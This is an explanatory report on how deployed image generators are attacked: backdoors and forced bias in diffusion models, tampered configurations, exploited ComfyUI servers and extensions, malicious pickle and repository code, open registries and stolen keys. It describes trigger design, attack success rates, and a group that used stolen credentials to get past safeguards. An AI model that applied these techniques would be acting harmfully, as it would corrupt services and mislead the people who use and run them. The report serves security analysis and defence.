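# How deployed image generators can be attacked: model manipulation, forced biased output and configuration tampering

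## What is a deployed image generator made of, and what can an attacker change?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. Many leading generators are diffusion models, neural networks that have learned to recover an image step by step from random noise. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a modern model has billions of them.

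A deployed model is a trained model installed on a machine where it answers requests. It is part of a computer system with files, settings, a server, extensions, storage and a graphics processor (GPU). The attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can affect the system, is therefore much wider than the neural network.

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023) is a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that has covered image generators since its January 2025 edition. It divides the people involved into developers, operators, users and attackers. Its developers include anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) or configures it for a particular use. A hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it at home is therefore developer, operator and user at once, and nobody else checks the files.

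### From prompt to picture

When a user types "a president writing a letter" into a web page, a server receives the text along with a few settings. A large language model often then improves the wording before the image model receives it. Alt and colleagues list this rewording step among the places where an attacker can interfere.

The text then enters the pipeline, the chain of components that turns a prompt into an image. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for Diffusers, a widely used open library, describes the standard order. One or more text encoders turn the prompt into embeddings, vectors that guide the later steps. The pipeline also generates random noise. A denoiser, either a UNet or a diffusion transformer, predicts how much of that noise to remove or which way to push it. A scheduler, an algorithm with no trained weights, uses the prediction to take one step towards a clean image. This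 loop repeats for a set number of steps. It runs on latents, compressed representations that take less computation to process than pixels, so a decoder, one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), then expands the clean latent into a picture.

Let p be the prompt, E the text encoder, U the denoiser, S the scheduler and D the decoder. The pipeline first computes the embedding e = E(p). Starting from random noise z(T), it then computes z(t−1) = S(z(t), U(z(t), t, e)) for t = T down to 1, and decodes the result into the picture x = D(z(0)). The denoiser uses e at every step, so a single change to E affects the whole run. D runs once and never receives the prompt, so an attacker who tampers with it can easily spoil every picture but should find it much harder to make the decoder react to one particular word.

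The number of steps T is an inference parameter, a setting that applies when the model generates an image. Another is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. The starting noise normally differs between requests, so the same prompt produces different images, and a single odd image is weak evidence of tampering.

A content checker may inspect the generated image before the user gets it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes such a checker as part of the Stable Diffusion pipelines.

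Unlike diffusion models, common image-editing models predict an image one piece at a time, roughly as a language model predicts words (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026, *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*). Researchers still usually test attacks on open diffusion models because they can examine their components directly.

### Where the parts sit, and who can write to them

A diffusion model is stored on disk as a set of ordinary folders. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face has separate folders for the text encoder, the denoiser, the decoder, the scheduler and the safety checker, along with a 675-byte text file, `model_index.json`, that lists these components. The file identifies each component by the name of a software library and the name of a class in it, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the diffusers library's own notes. The file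 therefore determines which code loads which weights.

Inside the folders, the weights are usually stored in safetensors files and the settings in small JSON files, according to Hugging Face. Older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can contain executable code. Hugging Face's *Model files and layouts* warns that a pickled file may run malicious code and recommends safetensors instead. Some models come as one large file containing all the weights, a form common among users of the ComfyUI and Automatic1111 interfaces.

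The components are designed to be interchangeable. Hugging Face shows developers how to replace the decoder of Stable Diffusion XL with another publisher's version in a few lines of code, or to swap in a different denoiser and keep everything else. An attacker with write access would want to make the same changes. Developers can also use add-ons such as a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's style or subject matter without altering the original weights.

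The configuration files contain default parameters, but the program that calls the pipeline can override them, so a person who inspects only the files may miss a change in the server's code or in an extension. From here on, "configuration" means all the settings outside the weights: the component list, inference parameters, prompt templates, and server and extension settings.

Who can change these components depends on the installation. On an ordinary server, administrators can change everything, and the account that runs the generation software can usually change at least the folder where it keeps downloaded models. A model's publisher can change what the next download contains. Members of the public should not be able to change any of it. The download folder deserves more attention than it usually gets, because versions of Diffusers before 0.38.0 checked the component list and any custom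 code, then loaded the model from a cached folder that could change in between, according to *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. (CVE is a public catalogue that assigns identifiers to disclosed vulnerabilities.) Another flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let a pipeline run custom code even when the user had not turned on the setting that permits it.

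A running generator also holds a copy of its weights in memory and makes images from that copy, so the weights in use can be wrong even when the file on disk is intact. Hugging Face says the text encoders and denoiser can need up to about 30 gigabytes, more than many consumer GPUs have. It describes a common workaround in which idle components stay in the computer's main memory and each moves to the GPU when it is needed.

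### Three things an attacker can bring about

Invalid output is an image that is corrupted, meaningless or unrelated to the request. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes how Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues at IBM altered a diffusion model so that a pair of blue eyeglasses in the input made it produce a cat.

Forced bias is a shift that an attacker causes in what a model depicts, measured against the untampered model on the same prompts. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that prompts about a president writing tended to produce a bald president in a red tie. The picture still shows a president writing, but the attacker has chosen details that the user left open.

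An attacker can target the language model that rewrites prompts by changing its configuration. Alt and colleagues imagine an attacker who manipulates this model into adding a brand name to every prompt, so that the brand appears in the images. If the attacker does this by editing the model's standing instructions, no weights in the system change.

That example is also one of forced bias. The categories inevitably overlap because invalid output and forced bias are kinds of output, while a changed configuration is a state of the system that can cause either. A changed configuration may also have no visible effect for months, for example if an intruder switches off the content checker and nobody asks for anything it would have caught.

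The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes availability breakdowns, in which people lose timely and reliable access to a service, from integrity violations, in which the system performs wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. A generator that returns noise to everyone fits the first category. The bald president fits the second, as does the IBM cat, even though any user would call that picture broken. NIST uses the same two categories for generative systems, but it wrote these definitions for systems that predict or classify, so they apply only loosely here.

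### Forced bias and learned bias

Every image generator is biased before anyone attacks it, because its training data are lopsided. Alt and colleagues note that many generators show strong biases when they depict people of certain professions or backgrounds. A count of biased pictures from a suspect model can therefore indicate tampering only when compared with a count from the untampered model.

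Naseh and colleagues define the bias rate as the share of generated images that contain the target attribute. For each case, they wrote 300 test prompts and generated 20 images per prompt from both the tampered model and the clean one, for a total of 6,000 images from each model. For the bald president with the red tie, the rate was 64.6% in the tampered model and 12.0% in the clean one. In another case, they forced images of a Chinese person eating to show someone old. The tampered model's rate was higher here, at 68.8%, but the clean model already showed an old person in 43.9% of the images. The attack therefore added about 25 percentage points, compared with nearly 53 for the president.

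The choice of measure also affects the headline result. The paper's abstract reports that biases increase four- to eightfold. The increase was 5.4-fold for the president but only 1.6-fold for the old diner, where there was less room to rise.

Nobody can infer intent from these numbers. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same technique could make pictures of key professions more representative, and a developer who did that openly would produce the same kind of shift. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the original model, which is available for Stable Diffusion because its weights are published, but which customers of a closed service generally can't get.

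### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A backdoor is a hidden change that alters output only when a trigger is present. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), which studies attacks on text encoders, the attacker wants the model to produce chosen content or a chosen style when the trigger appears, and otherwise to behave like an unmodified model, with good images that follow the prompt. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a meaning or a feature of an input image, such as the blue eyeglasses.

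The threat depends heavily on who supplies the trigger. In *Tuning Just Enough*, the attacker adds it to the prompt once the model is in use. Naseh and colleagues chose pairs of everyday words, "president" with "writing" or "doctor" with "reading", so that innocent users would type them. An attacker who wants to influence other people's pictures needs triggers like these, or no trigger at all. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) includes models that have no backdoor but show an extreme bias whatever the prompt contains.

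A trigger isn't suspicious in itself either, and is a backdoor only if it is concealed. Some LoRA add-ons respond only to a special word, and Hugging Face advises users to look for it in the model's description.

In practice, a backdoor can also affect prompts that contain only part of its trigger. Naseh and colleagues backdoored a model to show professors as women when a prompt contained both "professor" and "cinematic". The model should have behaved normally when only one of the two words was present, but on average 48.8% of its images still showed the forced attribute, compared with about 15% for the clean model.

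The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that produce the attacker's intended output. High rates are common. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reports over 97.5% for its own method and high rates for the earlier methods it compares. When an attack replaces the requested picture with a particular cat, the success rate is a nearly complete measure of the attack's effect, because the clean model would almost never draw that cat. When an attack forces biased output, the success rate is the bias rate on triggered prompts, so measuring the attack's effect requires subtracting the clean model's bias rate.

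The measured success rate also depends on the prompts used. When Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 images from the single prompt "a photo of a doctor reading a book", every image showed a dark-skinned doctor, as they intended. Over 300 varied prompts, the rate was 80.8%. For the president target, the rate fell from 88.6% with a single prompt to 64.6% with varied prompts. A vision-language model labelled the images. On a set of 500, its labels matched those of human judges 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% for an added object, which is accurate enough for gaps this large. The varied-prompt rates are more relevant to a deployed generator because real users type different prompts.

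### Why a plausible picture hides the tampering

A user who asks for a president and gets static or a cat can see that something is wrong and complain. Forced bias can't be detected from a single image, because the clean model also produces a bald president in a red tie about one time in eight. The tampering only changes how often such images appear, and a user who makes four pictures and keeps the best one sees too few to notice the change.

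Naseh and colleagues argue that people check whether an image contains what they asked for and overlook the rest. On a standard score of how well image and text match, the tampered model got 19.7 on triggered president prompts and the clean model got 19.8, so a filter that looks for mismatched images would not detect the tampering. They add that a careful attacker would keep the bias rate well below 100%, since a president who is always bald starts to look odd. Their argument is persuasive, though the matching score does not measure whether people notice the bias. *AutoDebias* (2025) used their method to build 17 deliberately biased models as test cases, including product placement with Nike T-shirts, which an observer would have even less reason to suspect.

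Sun and colleagues embed a nearly invisible logo in a generated picture. When the user later asks a different, trustworthy editing model to add a handbag, for example, the logo can appear on the bag. This worked in 44.4% of cases when the attacker ran the image service and in 32.2% when the attacker only supplied a tampered model. The user cannot easily tell which of the two models caused the logo to appear.

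### Levels of access

An ordinary user can send prompts and see the results, which NIST calls query access. Unless the software has a flaw, the user can affect only their own pictures.

An attacker who supplies a model or extension doesn't need access to the victim's machine. In IBM Research's scenario, the attacker downloads a reputable model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and posts the result on another site for others to install. The attacker doesn't need the original training data. *Tuning Just Enough* describes an attack that works even when the attacker can alter only the text encoders. Attackers can also plant doctored pictures on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them, a route that Naseh and colleagues also consider. These attackers reach the deployed model through its supplier, who may be innocent.

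An intruder who breaks in over the network gains the rights of the compromised program, which may cover one settings page or the whole disk. An insider with write access already has the access an intruder wants. The operator can also be the attacker. Naseh and colleagues include a company that biases its own service, and Sun and colleagues include a free or cheap image site set up as bait.

Finally, another program on the same machine may share the memory or GPU that holds the loaded weights, even if it doesn't have permission to open the model's files.

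NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. For image generators, this separates attacks that can have the same result. An intruder who edits a prompt template can produce the same biased images as a supplier who fine-tunes an encoder.

| Component | Access needed to change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-rewriting language model and its template | Supplier of the language model; intruder or insider | A brand or attribute in every prompt, hence forced bias |
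| Text encoder weights | Model supplier; intruder or insider who can write to the files | Backdoor on a word or phrase; forced bias; images unrelated to the prompt |
| Denoiser weights | Model supplier; intruder or insider who can write to the files | Backdoor; forced bias; corrupted images |
| LoRA or other add-on weights | Supplier of the add-on; intruder or insider | Forced bias, with or without a trigger |
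| Decoder weights | Model supplier; intruder or insider who can write to the files | Corrupted or discoloured pictures for every prompt |
| Scheduler and inference parameters | User, for their own requests, where the service allows it; intruder or insider, for everyone's | Poor or invalid images |
| Component list (`model_index.json`) | Model supplier; intruder or insider | Different weights or code at the next start |
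| Content checker | Intruder or insider | Missing inspection, or wrongly blocked images |
| Server and extension code | Extension supplier; intruder or insider | Invalid output, forced bias or changed configuration |
| Loaded weights in memory | Another program on the same machine; intruder with control of the system | Invalid output or forced bias until the model reloads from clean files |

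## How do attackers reach the systems that run image generators?

To change a component of somebody else's image generator, an attacker can look for a server that anyone on the internet can use, get a victim to load a file or a model that contains code, overwrite a stored model before the victim's server fetches it, or steal a paying customer's credentials. Criminals have used open servers and stolen credentials against real image generators. The evidence on malicious files, model repositories and writable storage is thinner, and consists of disclosed software flaws, an internet scan and one mock-up.

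### Open ComfyUI servers

ComfyUI is a widely used program for running image models on one's own computer or a rented one. The user builds a workflow by connecting boxes called nodes, each of which does one job, such as loading a model or saving a picture. Anyone can write a custom node, which is ordinary Python code that runs inside ComfyUI. Installing one therefore gives its author whatever rights ComfyUI has on that machine.

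By default, ComfyUI accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to the Japanese news report *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Someone who runs it on a rented cloud GPU has to connect from another computer, and a single startup option makes ComfyUI accept connections from any address. Unless the owner also adds a login, anyone who finds the server can queue jobs on it.

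Some custom nodes for ComfyUI take Python code as input and execute it. This may be convenient for a hobbyist working alone, but on an open server it lets strangers not only make images at the owner's expense but also run any program with ComfyUI's permissions.

Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) documents a campaign that exploited this. On 12 March 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues what is connected to it, found an open directory at a hosting provider known for shielding criminal customers. The directory held the attacker's tools and grew from a handful of files to over a hundred within days. Censys also recovered scan logs and a command history.

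Censys counted more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers visible on the internet, after it had removed the many honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers). That is the number of servers an attacker could reach, and says nothing about how many the attacker took over. The logs are more informative on that point. The attacker had a list of 105,210 addresses at Amazon's, Google's and Oracle's cloud services. In one cycle the scanning tool worked through about 6,400 of them and recorded:

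| What the attacker's tool recorded | Servers |
|---|---|
| Live ComfyUI servers | 624 |
| Servers with ComfyUI-Manager, the extension that installs other extensions | 359 |
| Servers the tool confirmed as vulnerable | 214 |
| Servers that already had an exploitable node | 80 |
| Successful exploits | 97 |

On these figures, the attacker broke into about 16% of the live servers in a single cycle, and the tool started a new cycle every three to four hours. The count of 97 for that cycle may be too high, because it comes from the attacker's own log and Censys noticed that the attacker had run into many honeypots. Some of the servers in the logs also required a login when Censys checked them, either because the tool had misidentified them or because their owners had since locked them. Many others were open, and several responded in a way consistent with vulnerable nodes. Censys concludes that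 the technique has worked against real victims.

There were more break-ins than servers with an exploitable node because the attacker could supply the missing part. Where no suitable node was present, the tool asked ComfyUI-Manager to install one. Most of the successes came from a package that the attacker had written, which ran the malicious code during its own installation. An owner who had chosen every extension carefully was therefore still at risk if the Manager was open to strangers. (The Manager has had flaws of its own, including the poorly protected configuration directory in Tencent's *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager* (2026).)

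### What the intruders did once inside

The intruders wanted the hardware, and their malware used it to mine the cryptocurrencies Monero, on the main processor, and Conflux, on the GPU. Censys watched the attacker's mining account go from nothing on 11 March to a steady income by 28 March. A companion program could turn a machine into a proxy, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Censys suspects that the attacker meant to sell access to these proxies.

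Much of the malware's code was for dealing with rivals. It shut down other miners whose names matched any of more than 100 patterns, and when it found one particular competing botnet, it changed that botnet's settings to send the proceeds to the new attacker. It also gave its own processes names similar to those of normal system processes, and with administrator rights it could hide its files from the usual listing tools.

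An updated version of the malware, which Censys described on 8 April, set Nvidia GPUs to a mode that prevented other programs from using the card once the miner was running. An owner who then tried to generate an image would presumably have got an error. In NIST's terms, this is an availability breakdown, even though the attack did not change the model.

The attacker also changed ComfyUI itself so that the malware would survive a clean-up. The tool added a fake node called "GPU Performance Monitor", which reported the name of the GPU but also downloaded the malware again every six hours. It then replaced the default workflow, which ComfyUI loads at startup, with one that ran the malware, so restarting the machine would reinfect it even after the miner was deleted.

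The replaced workflow is a real case of configuration tampering on deployed image generators. The intruders used it to keep their access, but a workflow also determines which model ComfyUI loads, what text goes into the prompt and how many steps the model runs. An attacker who can overwrite that file could change any of these. The intruders also tried to keep the owner from noticing. Their malicious workflow produced a small blank picture so that it would finish without an error message, and the tool erased the prompt history afterwards.

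Neither Censys' account nor the public advisories on ComfyUI and Diffusers described below include a confirmed case of altered pictures. The blank placeholder doesn't count, since no user had asked for a picture. Attackers' preference for mining probably explains much of this. Mining pays within days and the same program works on every machine, whereas biased pictures are useful only to an attacker with a particular message or product to promote.

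But the absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Censys studied the attacker's tools but did not inspect what the victims' generators produced. Operators are also more likely to notice a miner, because it occupies the GPU, than a generator that draws presidents as bald somewhat more often than before.

### One careless extension

The campaign relied on nodes designed to run code. A flaw in an extension built for another purpose can also let attackers run code.

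On 12 November 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published note VU#944667 about ComfyUI-Easy-Use, an extension that bundles popular nodes and makes workflows easier to build. JVN, Japan's official site for such notices, published *ComfyUIのComfyUI-Easy-Use拡張機能における認証不要のパストラバーサルの脆弱性* (2026) a day later. The flaw is a path traversal, which lets someone make a program read or write files outside its intended folder. The faulty function was meant to save preview pictures for models, but an attacker could use it to replace the code of an installed node. ComfyUI would run the new code the next time it started.

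The attacker needs no account, and the owner doesn't have to click on anything. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to CERT/CC, the intruder gains the rights of the user who runs ComfyUI. The intruder can then read and change the models and workflows that this user can reach, and possibly take stored passwords and keys. An intruder with write access to the models could swap in a different text encoder or denoiser, but wouldn't need to touch the weights if the workflows were writable.

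The flaw affects versions 1.4.1 and earlier. Outsiders can exploit it only if they can reach the relevant functions without logging in. A home computer running ComfyUI with its default settings is not directly reachable from another machine.

The developer added a fix for the flaw to the public development version on 29 September but did not publish the next release, 1.4.2, until 14 November. For more than six weeks, anyone who read the project's code could see what had been wrong, while people who waited for releases had no fixed version to install. CERT/CC could not reach the developer and listed the product's status as unknown. The release notes for 1.4.2 list four changes but omit the security fix, so a user who reads them has little reason to update quickly. 日本時事新聞 describes no attacks that used the flaw.

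A related report from 27 September describes an attack that is in some ways more worrying, because the attacker does not need an open server. Model files can contain descriptive text, which ComfyUI-Easy-Use displayed without first making it harmless. If a user installed a doctored model and opened its information page, a script hidden in the description could run there and misuse the same preview function. The September fix also changed the information page, but the report was still marked as open on 15 November.

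ComfyUI's own code has had similar vulnerabilities. In August the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory titled *ComfyUI stored XSS and path traversal vulnerabilities* (2026). In stored XSS, as with the doctored description, an attacker leaves a script in stored data, and it runs in the browser of whoever views that data later.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

A script in a model's description still depends on a user opening the right page. With a pickle file, loading the file is enough.

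Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, such as a table of weights or a set of training examples. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. These instructions can call a function of the file author's choice, with inputs of the author's choice, so loading the file can start another program. Inspecting the data after loading a stranger's file doesn't help, because the code has already run.

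Safetensors files avoid this problem because they store only numbers and a description of how the numbers are arranged. But choosing safetensors protects owners only from the files they load themselves. CVE-2026-68771, a flaw in ComfyUI itself, let an attacker supply the pickle file.

VulnCheck's advisory *ComfyUI 0.23.0 Unauthenticated RCE via LoadTrainingDataset Pickle Deserialization* describes a flaw in a node that loads training data. VulnCheck is the security company that issued the flaw's CVE identifier. An attacker without an account could upload a crafted pickle file through a function meant for images, then queue a workflow in which the node loaded it. The code in the file would run with ComfyUI's privileges. VulnCheck rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected.

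Using safetensors for every model and never training anything would not have protected such a server, because the node only had to be available for an attacker to use it. Unlike the Censys attacker, someone exploiting this flaw also doesn't need a custom node that runs code or a copy of ComfyUI-Manager that will install one.

The ComfyUI project has fixed the flaw in its code. OSV's *CVE-2026-68771* (2026) dates the public record to 31 July 2026, months after Censys found the mining campaign, and the campaign's known tools used other methods. In August the vulnerability tracker HOL did not mark the flaw as known to be exploited. That label depends on someone detecting and reporting an attack, which people who leave a server open without a login may be less likely to do.

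### Model repositories that carry code

An attacker can also wait for the victim to download a model instead of attacking the victim's server directly. Developers usually get models from a repository, an online folder that holds the weights, the settings and sometimes Python code. The code can be there for a legitimate reason, since a model with a new kind of denoiser may need instructions that the standard library lacks.

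Hugging Face's Diffusers library has a setting called `trust_remote_code`. When it is off, which is the default, the library should refuse to run code from a repository. A flaw rated 8.8, CVE-2026-44513, made this setting ineffective. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the developers had put the check in the function that downloads a model. It should have been at the point where the library loads the code, because some ways of loading a model skip the download or download more than one thing.

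When a developer took a model from one repository and the pipeline code from another, the library looked for code only in the model repository's list of files. It found none there, so it ran the code from the other repository without checking it.

The library also skipped the check when the developer already had the model on disk and took only the pipeline code from a repository. There was no model to download, so the library never called the download function that led to the check.

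The library also skipped the check when a model on disk came with its own custom components, such as a modified denoiser listed in `model_index.json`. It treated the local copy as already approved and ran the code. This is most troubling for companies that copy outside models into their own storage as a precaution, because those copies weren't checked. An attacker with write access to the folder could also have added a component and waited for the next restart.

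Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security company Zafran Labs grouped this flaw with two others under the name FaceHugger, as The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports. One is CVE-2026-45804, mentioned earlier, in which files can change after the library has checked them. The other, CVE-2026-44827, let a file with a particular name get past the check.

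Zafran traces all of these vulnerabilities to a gap between the time of the check and the time of use. That describes CVE-2026-45804 well, because the attacker has to act within a short interval. It fits less well for models that were already on disk, where the library performed no check and so there was no interval to exploit. Fetching everything in a single request would therefore close the interval but would not protect local models. A check at the point of loading covers both local models and pipeline code from a second repository.

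Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released in early May 2026, fixed all three flaws. The number of people exposed is hard to estimate. The library had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, but automated systems download it repeatedly, and The Hacker News describes the affected users as those who load custom pipelines. The Hacker News also notes that companies build Diffusers into container images, which are ready-made software bundles that they install on their servers. Updating the library on a developer's laptop doesn't update the copy inside those bundles, so old versions could remain in use long after May.

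A victim still has to load the malicious model, so the attacker must offer one that people want to use or alter one they already trust. HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), a record last checked against its source on 26 November 2026, does not mark CVE-2026-44513 as known to be exploited.

### Storage that strangers can write to

Attackers can easily alter a trusted model if its owner has left the storage open. Companies keep container images (packaged software, not pictures) in a registry, a server from which their other machines fetch the latest version. The package for an image generator may include the model's weights. Anyone who can write to the registry can then change the model on every machine that fetches from it, without breaking into any of them.

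Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser of the security company Trend Micro searched all public IPv4 internet addresses for such registries. Their paper *Silent Sabotage* reports that 8,817 registries seemed meant to be private but required no login, and that 6,259 of these (about 71%) were open to uploads from anyone.

They inferred this from how the servers responded to different kinds of request, without uploading anything. Their estimate is plausible because an independent researcher they cite found 4,569 open registries and managed to upload harmless container images to 3,719 of them (81%).

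Oliveira and Fiser then examined the contents of 3,579 registries. They found 480 container images related to AI, compared with none in 2023, and extracted 1,453 different models. Their examples include traffic inspection and face recognition for "smart city" companies. The scan shows that models are kept in open storage. However, they do not report how many of the models generated pictures, or how many were in registries that accepted uploads, so the scan can't be used to estimate how many image generators someone could have altered.

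Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between software frameworks. An ONNX file stores its weights in readable form and has no built-in signature to show who made it or whether anyone has changed it. To show what an attacker could do with such a file, Oliveira and Fiser staged an attack in a closed test environment. They took a container image from an open registry, extracted its ONNX model and edited selected weights. Then they repackaged the model and put the container image back, so that the next machine to request it would receive the altered version.

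The model was not an image generator, and the two researchers give no measurements of how it behaved before and after it was altered. Their demonstration supports the claim that an altered model can travel through an open registry to the machines that use it. This should hold for Stable Diffusion too, since a registry handles all container images alike. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of what the altered model would do. Changing weights at random could easily ruin a generator's pictures. To make a generator favour a bald president while everything else looks normal, an attacker needs something like the fine-tuning that Naseh and colleagues used, which takes more work but can be done on the attacker's own machine.

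Safetensors would not stop this attack either. The format keeps code out of a weight file, but it does not check whether the weights have been altered, so a tampered file loads normally. To detect the change, the machine that fetches the model needs to verify the file against a signature or a trusted checksum.

### Stolen cloud credentials

Customers of a hosted image service send requests to the model over the internet and never have its files. Each request includes an API key, a secret string the service uses to identify the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the account.

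Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content on the Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It found that thieves had collected the keys from public websites, and it sued ten people in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announces an amended complaint that names the main developers of the tools involved.

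The group is known as Storm-2139. Malpedia, a reference site on malware and cybercrime groups, links it to DALL-E, OpenAI's image model. The group used the stolen accounts to bypass the service's safeguards and make harmful pictures, including intimate images of people who had not consented. It also resold the access to others.

An ordinary API key gives what NIST calls query access. Someone who steals a key can generate images at the customer's expense, but this doesn't change the model's weights or other customers' images. Most of what is publicly known about Storm-2139 is therefore misuse of an image model rather than manipulation of one. According to Malpedia's summary, Microsoft accuses four people of having "modified customer systems", which could mean they changed settings, but the summary doesn't explain what they modified.

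Other credentials give an attacker more access. A key to a company's cloud storage may let its holder replace the stored model, and an administrator's password may open the prompt templates and server settings. Such credentials may be kept on the generator's own server, so the possible theft of credentials through ComfyUI-Easy-Use matters even to an owner who restores every altered file, because stolen credentials remain valid until someone revokes them. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported in August that hackers were exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning models, to steal cloud credentials and other secrets. MLflow does not generate images, but a team that builds an image generator may well use it.

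## What happens when an attacker changes the configuration?

An attacker who can edit a generator's settings can change its output without training a model or altering any weights. Extreme inference parameters can ruin every picture. Edited instructions can change what the people in the pictures look like while the pictures stay sharp and on topic. Changes to server and extension settings can do more damage. In ComfyUI, flaws in an extension let outsiders loosen the rules on what the server would install, and an attacker who can install code on a server can change everything else on it.

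### The guidance scale

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance, the method behind the guidance scale. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all use it, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

Ho and Salimans trained a single network on labelled images and withheld the label at random, so the network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. A text-to-image model does the same with prompts. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions: e_c, with the prompt, and e_u, with an empty prompt. The program then combines them:

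e = e_u + s(e_c − e_u)

Here s is the guidance scale, which multiplies the prompt's contribution, e_c − e_u. The scheduler uses e as the denoiser's prediction.

Each prediction is an array of numbers. Suppose that at one position e_u is 0.2 and e_c is 0.5. With s = 0, the result is 0.2, and the prompt has no influence. With s = 1, it is 0.5, the prediction with the prompt. With s = 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and with s = 30, it is 9.2. The noise in these models has a standard deviation of 1, so a true noise value of 9.2 almost never occurs.

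We can calculate what such a value does to the picture. Ho and Salimans describe a noisy latent as z = αx + σε, where x is the clean value, ε is the noise, and α and σ depend on how far the process has got. The program estimates the clean value as (z − σe)/α, where e is the predicted noise. Let α be 0.6, σ be 0.8 and the true clean value be 1.0, and suppose the prompted noise prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. Then z is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

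| Guidance scale s | Combined prediction e | Estimated clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.45 | −1.6 |
| 30 | 9.2 | −10.6 |

The estimate falls short of the true value by (s − 1)(σ/α)(e_c − e_u). This gap grows linearly with the guidance scale s and is largest in the early steps, when σ is large compared with α. At a scale of 30, the latent can end up far outside the range the decoder learned to handle, which usually produces garish colours and broken shapes.

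The example makes 7.5 look worse than it is. In a real latent, the two predictions usually differ by much less than 0.3, and some overshoot is useful because it makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans describe guidance as trading variety for the quality of individual images. In their illustration with three simple classes, each class shrinks into a smaller region as guidance gets stronger.

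An attacker could use that loss of variety to bias the pictures, which would be less noticeable than ruining them. If a model already draws most engineers as men, a moderately higher scale could make it draw even more of them as men. Ho and Salimans did not measure the demographics of generated people, though, so it is a guess that this effect exists, and its size is unknown. The attacker also couldn't choose the direction of the bias, since guidance would only strengthen associations the model already has.

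If an attacker sets the guidance scale to 0, the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline in Diffusers still produces a weakly guided picture that follows the prompt. It turns guidance off at scales of 1 or below and uses the prompted prediction alone. Applying the guidance formula at 0 should instead give a clean picture unrelated to the prompt, which counts as invalid output.

Publications also differ in how they number the scale. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) uses the formula above. Ho and Salimans use a weight w that equals s − 1, so a weight of zero gives the plain prompted prediction. In *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023), however, zero means that the model ignores the prompt. An administrator who compares a suspicious setting with a published recommendation has to check which convention each one follows.

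### Schedulers and negative prompts

The scheduler supplies α and σ, so an attacker can also spoil pictures by giving it the wrong settings. If the resulting noise estimate for a latent is too low, the scheduler subtracts too little noise and leaves grain in the picture. If the estimate is too high, it subtracts too much and damages the image underneath. The next step starts from the faulty result.

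A worse mismatch occurs when the scheduler treats the denoiser's output as the wrong quantity. Some denoisers predict the noise, while others predict the velocity, a mixture of noise and image given by αε − σx. With the values above, the correct velocity is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.5. A scheduler that treated this number as noise would estimate a clean value of about 2.3 instead of 1.0, even though the denoiser's prediction was correct.

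Someone investigating the broken pictures might suspect the weights first. A check of the weight files would find nothing wrong, because the scheduler's settings are in a small text file of their own. An innocent mistake, such as copying that file from a different model, causes the same fault. (CWE, the public catalogue of kinds of software weakness, has an entry for insecure inference parameters, CWE-1434.)

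An attacker can instead force biased output with a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not contain. Software for Stable Diffusion uses it in place of the empty prompt and computes e = e_n + s(e_c − e_n), where e_n is the prediction for the negative prompt. This pushes the picture away from that description. If e_n is 0.4 and e_c is still 0.5, a scale of 7.5 gives 1.15 instead of 2.45, so the denoising moves toward a different picture even though the user's prompt hasn't changed.

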